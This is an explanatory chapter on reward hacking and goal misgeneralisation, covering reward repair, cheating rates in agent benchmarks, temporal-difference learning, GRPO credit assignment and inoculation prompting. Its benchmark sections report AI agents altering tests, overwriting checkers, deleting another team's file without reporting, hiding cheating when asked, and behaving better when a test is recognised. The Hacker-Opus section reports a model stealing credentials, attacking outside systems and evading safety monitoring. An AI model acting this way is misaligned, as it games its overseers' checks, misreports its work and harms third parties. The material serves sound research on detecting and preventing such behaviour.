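In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) find and correct the errors that an agent exploits, rather than guard against every possible error. A person writes a reward function, R-hat, and an agent trains on it. The person then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy. A network learns a correction, g, from these comparisons, the next agent trains on R-hat + g, and the cycle repeats.

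Three terms guide the correction. The first makes the corrected reward agree with the person's choices. The second keeps the correction near zero for pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. For pairs that it ranked wrongly, the third keeps the correction near zero for the behaviour the person preferred, so the method lowers the reward for bad behaviour rather than raising it for good behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too generous somewhere, as with the boat that circled its lagoon.

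In the vacuum cleaner example, "suck and dump in turn" earns 5 and "clean and wait" earns 1, but the owner prefers the second. Raising the reward for waiting could reverse the order, but the third term discourages this because the preferred behaviour includes waiting. Dumping occurs only in the behaviour that the owner rejected, so the method would penalise dumping instead, and any correction below −0.8 per dump would reverse the order. A correction of −1 is the patch that a designer would try first. The machine could still leave cleaning to the last moment, and the owner can object to that only after an agent has done it, which is why the method needs several rounds.

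Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on Pan and colleagues' simulations. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. They also prove that, in small environments and under further assumptions, a variant learns about as efficiently as an earlier method with a known guarantee. The experiments generated comparisons by applying a formula to the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people. A real person could miss an exploit, for example if the dirt were under a rug, and the method would then leave the exploit in place.

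In this method, the reference policy only has to provide a useful contrast with what the agent does, so it does not have to be good. The KL penalty requires a good reference policy because it holds the agent close to that policy.

### How often current models cheat

Developers of language models can correct a grader between one model and the next, and the newest models exploit graders less in at least one large comparison. The safety firm Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. For 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further scores from the same test.

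| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. In the two cases where the table includes an older and a newer model from the same company, the older one cheated more. Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, stronger agents exploited a fixed reward more, but that pattern did not hold across successive language models. The two findings are compatible because each new model trains on different rewards and its developers have had time to close loopholes.

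The margins of error are wide. According to Faisal, the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the leaders may not be reliable. The test also counts behaviour other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and then finished without filing a report. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

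Other tests give quite different rates, even for models of similar age. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on hacking exercises, in which the agent must find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. Attempts to cheat ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), according to the Chinese-language article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the evaluation software for answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit cheating when asked.

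Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found much more cheating on similar exercises than earlier audits, which had found rates of 0.3% and 3.4%. Across 22 models, agents appeared to solve 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which offers shortcuts such as skipping a check or tampering with a scoring function, reports lower rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

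Some of the variation comes from what the agents are told. Kouremetis reduced the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% by listing forbidden behaviours and warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more with a warning than without. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure.

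Researchers usually rely on human readers or a judge model to spot cheating, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically record when an agent uses one. This count is exact for the planted loopholes but leaves out any others the agent finds.

A low rate of cheating may also reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the alignment researcher peralice (2026) put models in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. In another set of tests, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most environments, but in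 some of the remaining cases the numbers in its description of its solution differed from those in its code. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the 34% rate without the added line is far above the 4.1% that Gray Swan measured for the same model.

Most of these tests examine agents one at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests meant acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

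## What does the agent learn on top of the reward?

Training links situations and actions with reward, and those links guide the agent's next attempt before a grader scores it. Some algorithms build these links by learning how much reward to expect from each situation. Others, including a common method for training language models, change the agent's behaviour directly without separately estimating expected reward.

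### How value spreads back from the reward

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat may reach a dead end many steps after a wrong turn, and the dead end doesn't show which turn was wrong. The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later result.

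Temporal-difference learning tackles this problem one step at a time. The agent doesn't wait for the end of the episode. It compares its estimate of a state's value with what it finds one step later, and the gap is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

A positive error means that the step went better than the agent expected. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

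new V(state) = V(state) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the one-tile vacuum cleaner has its original reward of +1 each time it sucks up dirt. The task never ends, gamma is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. Both states start with a value of 0, and the machine alternates between sucking up dirt and dumping it.

| Step | Action | Reward | TD error | Value of dirty tile | Value of clean tile |
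|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suck | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Dump | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.225 |
| 3 | Suck | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.225 |
| 4 | Dump | 0 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Long run | Either | 1 or 0 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |

At step 2, value spreads back from the dirty tile to the clean one. Dumping dirt gives no reward, but it leads to a dirty tile, which already has an estimated value of 0.5. After discounting, the error is 0.45, and the clean tile's estimate rises by half of that. The estimates stop changing once each equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 4.74 = 5.26 for the dirty tile and 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 for the clean one. The agent now values a dirty tile more than a clean one, although the reward function only rewards removing dirt.

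The repaired reward, a point for every step that ends with a clean tile, would produce the same two values on this loop, since it also gives 1 for sucking and 0 for dumping. The two rewards differ in effect only when the agent compares actions. Q-learning, a relative of the rule above, stores a value for each action in each state. As Aronowitz explains in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, it moves that value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value but sometimes picks one at random, so it also learns the values of the alternatives.

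On a clean tile, dumping is worth 4.74. Waiting one step and then resuming the loop is worth 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26 under the original reward, so the agent dumps. Under the repaired reward, waiting earns an extra point and is worth 5.26. The agent would therefore stop dumping, and the values of both states would rise to 10.

### Lights, juice and dopamine

A secondary reinforcer, in psychology, is something that becomes rewarding because it leads to reward. Dirt is a secondary reinforcer for the vacuum cleaner. Laboratory monkeys and apes learn to trade tokens for food, even though the tokens are inedible and look nothing like the food. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021) describes free-ranging long-tailed macaques that steal objects and barter them for food.

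The best-known evidence for something like a TD error in the brain comes from recordings of single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

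Schultz and colleagues point out that a TD error behaves the same way. Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments, one step before a juice reward of 1, with no discounting and a learning rate of 0.5.

| Trial | TD error at the light | TD error at the juice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

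The juice is as good on the last trial as on the first, but by then the light predicts it, so only the light is surprising.

The same arithmetic explains an effect called blocking. A rat learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and food still follows. The rat's behaviour shows that it learns nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes calls this "finders keepers". A child learns early on that eating candy predicts certain rewards. If the child learns years later that certain brain signals predict the same rewards, those signals don't become appealing, because there is no error left. This is one reason to doubt that a trained agent must come to want the reward itself.

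Later experiments strengthened the case for TD errors in some ways and weakened it in others. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) reports that, in a task with several steps, the responses of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely matched the size of the TD error as well as its direction. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) describes causal evidence too. Mice spend more time in places where researchers stimulate their dopamine neurons, and they learn to press a lever for the stimulation. Some keep pressing even when the stimulation comes with a foot shock.

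Other results don't fit the simple rule. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons respond to cues that had never preceded a reward but whose value the rats could infer. Under the rule above, value spreads only along sequences the agent has experienced. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which researchers triggered dopamine bursts while rats were learning. The rats learned which events followed which cues, but the cues before the bursts did not gain value. The paper argues that earlier stimulation studies missed this because they did not usually test situations in which the brain would produce its own prediction error.

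*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (February 2026) reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the gap, so the total learned in a given time doesn't depend on the number of cue-reward pairings. This challenges models with a fixed learning rate α, which predict that an animal should learn more from ten pairings in an hour than from one. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) describes general agreement that prediction errors drive learning, but much controversy about how the brain computes them.

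None of this affects the vacuum cleaner, whose programmer chose the update rule. It does affect how much the rule can explain about people.

### Human values as learned values

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto treated evolution as a designer that chooses rewards, since an animal can't observe its own evolutionary fitness and has to learn from signals such as pain and taste. Sotala (2016) adds in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that if evolution supplies the reward function, the brain has to learn a value function from it, and proposes that human values are part of what the brain learns.

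On this account, a value is a concept that groups together situations in which a person has received rewards. The concept carries a positive or negative feeling, which psychologists call affect, and this feeling stores an estimate of how good such situations are. Sotala cites DeepMind's Atari-playing agent as some support for this. In Space Invaders, its network gave similar representations to some screens that looked different but had similar expected rewards, and it separated screens that looked alike but had different expected rewards.

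Feelings also spread the way value does. A person attacked on a street may later feel fear at the thought of walking there. Someone afraid of snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest the zoo, and then about whatever leads to those occasions.

Sotala prefers this account to the economist's notion of preference, which records what a person chooses but not why. American law once held that landowners controlled the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. An agent with only a record of the old preference would count every flight as a violation, but one that modelled what landowners valued about their land could recognise that they lost little.

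Sotala divides values into instrumental ones, which lose their appeal when they no longer lead to reward, and intrinsic ones, which keep it. Temporal-difference learning explains the first kind well. If the juice stops coming, the light's value falls from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, and on towards 0. But the rule would also reduce an intrinsic value that no longer led to reward, unless the person stopped learning or avoided situations that would correct it. The values that people hold most firmly are therefore the hardest for this part of the theory to explain.

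Another difficulty is that the brain handles wanting and liking separately, and researchers can suppress one without the other. A value function that guides choices looks more like wanting. Sotala focuses on liking, arguing that wanting something without liking it is more like a compulsion than a value, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. Sotala also concedes that the framework is not specific enough to yield new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires.

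Aronowitz argues that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up their options, outside any estimate of reward. Masha, for example, grew up in a religious Jewish home and is now a sincere atheist. Her feelings and stated beliefs are secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or not?", and the question affects what she eats. The way a robot's states are divided can similarly limit what it learns to value. Osei's cleaning robot hid dirt under a rug. If its states recorded only what the sensor detected, a clean square and a square with hidden dirt would count as one state with one value, however much the robot learned.

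### A spider out of sight

*Reward Function Design* distinguishes two places where an agent can generalise from one situation to another. The agent can generalise downstream of the reward signal, where the values it learns extend to situations that resemble earlier ones. It can also generalise upstream, where a learned component helps to compute the reward and so extends the reward itself to new situations.

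Byrnes gives the example of a big spider, which is bad for survival whether a person sees it or only has good reason to think it is nearby. Genes can build a detector for a visible spider, because it can work from what reaches the eyes, but not for an unseen spider that the person only believes is there.

Suppose generalisation happens only downstream. Seeing the spider has a value of −1, and thinking about the hidden spider has a value of −0.6 because it resembles seeing it. Each time the person thinks about the hidden spider and no penalty follows, an update with a learning rate of 0.5 halves that value, first to −0.3, then to −0.15 and then to −0.075. Closing one's eyes would soon be an effective way to reduce the fear. Some fear would survive only if hidden spiders often came back into view.

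If generalisation happens before the reward is computed, a learned predictor responds to the belief because it resembles the sight of a spider, and triggers a real penalty. The fear persists because the penalty keeps confirming it.

This arrangement would also explain an experiment that Sotala cites. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats that are short of salt want it even before they have tasted it in that state. A value stored from earlier tastes would still be negative. Byrnes suggests in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that a learned predictor estimates how much salt a plan will bring, and an innate circuit that monitors the body's needs turns the estimate into a reward or a penalty. The experiment fits this hypothesis about the brain but does not prove it.

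Most reward functions in AI research leave all generalisation to what the agent learns from the reward, such as a value function or policy. A reward model is an exception, because it extends human judgements to responses that nobody has judged. If a value function overrates a state, the agent will visit the state, get less reward than expected and correct the estimate. But if a reward model overrates a response, the agent gets the high reward it expected, and further training makes the response more common.

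### Eight answers, three passes

A value function for a language model is usually another network of similar size, which takes a lot of memory and computing power. It is also hard to train, because the reward typically arrives only after the last token (a word or part of a word). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that does without one, called group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward replaces the value function's estimate. Each answer then gets a weight, called its advantage:

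A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a coding task. Two solve it, one passes by altering the tests, and five fail. The grader gives 1 to each pass and 0 to each failure, so the mean is 0.375. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) uses a standard deviation formula that divides by the group size, which gives 0.484 here. Each of the three passes, including the one with altered tests, gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each of the five failures gets −0.77.

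Altering the tests can earn more when the task is hard. The advantage of a pass depends on how many other answers passed.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | No failures |

If the two honest answers had failed as well, the tampering would have earned about twice as much.

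Although every token in an answer receives the same credit, comparing answers within a group partly separates the tokens that affect the result from those that don't. Suppose all eight answers are equally long and begin with the same sentence. The credit for that sentence totals 3 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.77, which is 0 apart from rounding, so training has no net effect on it. The command that alters the tests appears in only one answer and receives the full +1.29. Over many groups, training reinforces whatever appears in passing answers but not in failing ones. It also reinforces harmless habits that happen to occur in a passing answer, until later groups cancel the effect.

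Assigning credit to individual actions gets harder as runs get longer. Zhang (2026) reports in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that answers to mathematical problems range from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, while agents often use 100,000 to 500,000 over dozens of turns. One wrong tool call on the third turn can ruin a run, and the many correct actions after it then receive the same penalty. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, most of which propose ways to assign credit to smaller parts of a run.

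Zhang shows with a small proof that assigning credit to individual actions takes more than a record of what happened. Suppose an agent restarts a server in half its runs and leaves it alone in the other half, and every run succeeds. Two different situations could produce these same logs. In the first, restarting always works, and leaving the server alone would have failed in the runs where the agent restarted it. In the second, leaving it alone always works, and restarting would have failed in the other runs. Restarting deserves credit in the first case and blame in the second. Telling them apart requires restoring the situation just before the choice and trying both actions.

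Researchers are also trying to bring value functions back. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) give the value network other attempts at the same problem, along with their rewards, so that it can estimate at each token how likely the current attempt is to succeed. The network must not be given the outcome of the attempt it is evaluating, because its estimate would then equal the reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Manvi and colleagues report more accurate credit and faster improvement. In one example where the model makes a mistake and later recovers, the value network penalises the mistake and rewards the correction.

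Better credit assignment doesn't help against a bad grader. Suppose the coding model has a 40% chance of passing until it runs a command that alters the tests, which raises the chance to nearly 100%. An accurate value function would give that command an advantage of about +0.6 and give little to the rest of the answer. The model would learn to alter the tests faster than it does when the credit is spread over thousands of tokens.

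### Where the link sits

Anyone who opens the vacuum cleaner's memory can read that a dirty tile has a value of 5.26 and a clean one 4.74. Group-relative training produces no such list. It changes the model's weights so that the command to alter tests becomes more likely in contexts similar to the one where it led to passing tests and a reward. Whether the model uses the command in a new kind of task therefore depends partly on which features make contexts similar.

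Animals seem to learn some links of this kind too. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025) describes a second dopamine signal in mice, which strengthens the link between a sound and a movement each time the mouse repeats the movement in response to the sound, regardless of the outcome's value. Mice can't learn a task from this signal alone, but it turns behavior learned from reward into stable habits. The comparison with language models is loose because in group-relative training the reward itself changes the policy.

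A model without a separate value network may still represent how well it is doing. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained small networks called probes to predict from a language model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. The probes worked about as well using less than 1% of the neurons, which Xu and colleagues call value neurons. Another small group of neurons tracked TD errors. One of these peaked when the model found a key step in a solution and dipped when it made a logical error.

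Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. The model's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they switched off the same number of random neurons. In a separate test on one layer, recall of facts hardly changed. This suggests the neurons matter for reasoning in particular, but Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may simply be unusually active.

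The value neurons' predictions are only modestly accurate. Before the model has written anything, they score 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while predictions based on question length alone score 0.62. Similar neurons also appear in general-purpose chat models such as Llama 3.1, so they may not come from training on checked answers.

These experiments also do not show whether the neurons represent correctness or high reward. In mathematics, the two nearly always occur together. In the coding example, one of the eight answers earns a high reward without solving the task, and a probe trained on the test results would receive the same label for that answer as for the two that solved it.

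## Which goal does an agent learn when several fit the same reward?

Rewards distinguish between two goals only in situations where pursuing one goal yields a different reward from pursuing the other. If training contains no such situations, the rewards fit both goals equally well, and the agent may learn either one. This can happen even when the reward function matches the intended objective exactly.

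Goal misgeneralisation happens when the agent then enters a new situation and competently pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use "goal" to describe behaviour, without requiring the agent to represent a goal internally or want anything. The failure differs from reward hacking because the agent does badly on the reward it was trained on, whereas the boat that circled its lagoon kept earning points.

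### A coin that never moved

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

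The reward was sound, but in training an agent could earn the same 10 points with any of four goals: "get the coin", "go right", "go to the wall" or "do whatever earns reward". In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) look for this last kind of goal in language models.

An agent that ignores the coin still hits it often, because the coin is often in its path. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 percentage points more than an agent that chose at random among three ways of moving right. The paper suggests that even this small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

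Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which some of the coins were placed randomly. Agents missed the coin far less often when just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares helped more. An agent can reach the end without earning a reward only in levels where the coin is placed randomly.

A little variety in training does not always solve the problem. In a second experiment, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner had long stopped earning the reward every time.

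Sometimes even the designer has not decided which goal is right. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training levels were consistent with either goal.

When several goals fit the same reward, which one the agent learns depends on the network and the training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that rely on simple features or that they can achieve more often than the intended one. An environment with keys and chests illustrates the second tendency. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and it trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In test levels with twice as many keys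 as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the keys shown in its inventory display. Marklund and colleagues showed that a small reward for a means can turn it into an end, but this agent treated keys as an end even though collecting them had never earned it any reward.

### A policy and a value function that disagree

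The CoinRun agent was trained with PPO, which trains a policy and a value function at the same time, and the two learned different things. Langosco and colleagues compared the value function's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The value function had linked reward with being at the wall, while the policy had linked it with moving right. Anyone using the value function to predict where this agent was heading would have been wrong.

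An agent can learn the wrong goal even when it can observe its rewards. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, its partner always visited them in that order, so "follow your partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" earned the same reward. At test time, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent still followed its partner, even though it could observe the repeated negative rewards it received.

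When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This failure of ability does less damage, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this task, while the competent follower scores far below zero.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

A designer who knew which situations separate the goals could add more of them to training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for a training method that finds these situations without the designer having to know them. Their method uses the agent's regret on each level, which is the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own.

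Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. One agent always goes to the corner. Another heads for the cheese wherever it is but gets lost 2% of the time in every maze.

| Agent | Average return in training | Largest regret on any level |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 1 |
| Goes to the cheese, sometimes gets lost | 0.98 | 0.02 |

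Standard training maximises average return, so it favours the agent with the wrong goal, which is to reach the corner. An agent trained to keep its largest regret small has to go for the cheese, because a single maze with the cheese elsewhere is enough to give an agent that heads for the corner a large regret.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a trained agent may fall up to ε below the best possible average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the share of training levels that separate the goals is no larger than ε, some agent within that tolerance pursues the wrong goal wherever the goals conflict. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such an agent. They also prove that an agent within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε on any mix of levels from the same space, however different it is from the training mix.

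In practice, an algorithm stores levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and trains the agent mostly on those with the highest estimates. A more flexible version also makes small random changes to the stored levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared these methods with standard training in three grid worlds, varying the share of levels that distinguished between the goals.

With standard training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The share needed was similar in the keys-and-chests task, but only 1% in a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Langosco and colleagues' 2% therefore does not apply generally. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The best one succeeded in all three tasks at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to 0.001%.

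That best version used a separate program to calculate the highest possible return on each level, which designers can seldom do. The practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved there. If the agent has always hoarded keys on a level, its best return may be no better than its latest one. The estimated regret is then close to zero, and the algorithm neglects a level it should repeat. In the keys-and-chests task, the flexible method with this estimate did worse than standard training.

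When it was given no levels that separated the goals, the flexible method succeeded only if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into one that did.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels. If it isn't, finding those levels and training on them makes the problem worse. One response is to let the agent see such situations without rewarding it there. *CoinRun* reports that a second agent generalised correctly when it continued learning in levels with moved coins but received no reward information in them. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the wall are separate, but something other than the reward must then determine which one it pursues.

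### What cheating teaches a language model

Language models can learn the wrong goal from examples even without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten sample dialogues that each showed it asking the user for two unknown values and then evaluating an expression such as j + o − 6. When the new expression was 6 + 2, Gopher responded "What's 6?" The examples fit both the goal of asking for any unknown values and the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

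In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the reward is often wrong in exactly the situations where "solve the problem" and "make the tests pass" lead to different behavior. If the model can tamper with the tests, it can pass them without solving the problem and still earn the reward. In the environment from *Steering RL Training*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, can either solve programming problems or overwrite the function that checks its answers. Nobody told it to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating, but it learned to overwrite the function in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards cheated 79% of the time.

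A model that cheats by overwriting one function may have learned only that narrow habit, or it may have learned a broader goal such as "get a high mark by any means available" or "disregard what the user wants". All three lead to the same action in the training environment but to very different actions elsewhere.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested how broadly a large model generalizes from training that rewards cheating. At Anthropic, they trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments from the company's regular training that they knew were open to cheating. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what normal training might produce if the company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

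Hacker-Opus later did serious harm in simulated hacking exercises. In one, it was told that it had access to the real internet and that every target outside the exercise was off limits. It attacked another organisation's systems even after describing them as real. In a second simulation, it stole login credentials, moved through a computer cluster and tried to take over the grader. In a third, it found notes by an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked the site to get the answer key. Before it was trained on hackable environments, the same model never launched an unauthorised attack.

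Hacker-Opus also misbehaved well outside programming. It gave advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. But it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no reward to gain from misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. So the model had learned something broader than fooling the 80 graders it had encountered, but narrower than misbehaving in general.

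These simulations imitated real events. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another that the UK AI Security Institute reported. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which is a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating during training is a plausible contributor to such incidents. Their comparison of the model before and after training supports this, but it can't by itself separate the effect of cheating from that of a large amount of additional reinforcement learning.

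The result also casts doubt on ordinary safety tests. Qi and colleagues say it is very hard to tell from the usual behavioural evaluations that anything is wrong with Hacker-Opus. Most such tests resemble the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, because the harmful goal and the intended one lead to the same answers.

### Permission to cheat

If a cheat fits several goals, a developer can try to change which goals it fits. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) do this with inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, such as an instruction to hard-code a solution to pass the tests. When later prompts omit this request, the model cheats less than one trained on the same examples without it.

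This counterintuitive method makes sense if training changes a model only as much as the examples require. When a model hard-codes an answer to an ordinary request, it disregards what the user wanted, and training strengthens whatever led it to do so. If the prompt asks for hard-coding, the model can give the same answer just by following instructions, so it can learn from the example without becoming less inclined to do what users want.

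Wichers and colleagues tested the technique in four settings, all using supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given examples. The technique reduced the unwanted behaviour with little loss of the abilities the researchers wanted the model to gain. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the model produces its own examples and can discover new cheats during training.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, ran such a test with an arithmetic game. The model gets a list of whole numbers and a target, and it must reach the target using each number once. From 3, 5 and 7, for example, it can make 22 as 3 × 5 + 7. It writes its answer as a small program and also hands back the program that tests the answer. The grader gives full reward if the one passes the other, which leaves three ways to cheat:

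- replace the test with one that accepts anything
- delete the part of the test that checks whether each number occurs only once
- swap the problem for an easier one and solve that

Without any countermeasure, the model learned to replace the test in most of its attempts. When the researchers gave it permission to cheat during training, it cheated less after they removed the permission, but even the best of several wordings didn't eliminate the cheating. In a version of the game where only half the problems allowed cheating, giving permission worked as well as the researchers' own method, described below.

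They also tried an internal counterpart to permission. They calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between cheating and honest attempts, added it to the model's activity throughout training, and removed it afterwards. The idea is that the model doesn't need to develop a tendency to cheat if the added activity already supplies one. This also reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

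### Punishing lies and punishing detected lies

The most obvious countermeasure is a penalty, but Steven Byrnes explains in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that an agent may learn the wrong lesson from it. A negative reward for lying, which sounds like a good idea, is the same thing as a negative reward for getting caught lying, which sounds like a bad one, because the penalty arrives only when something detects the lie.

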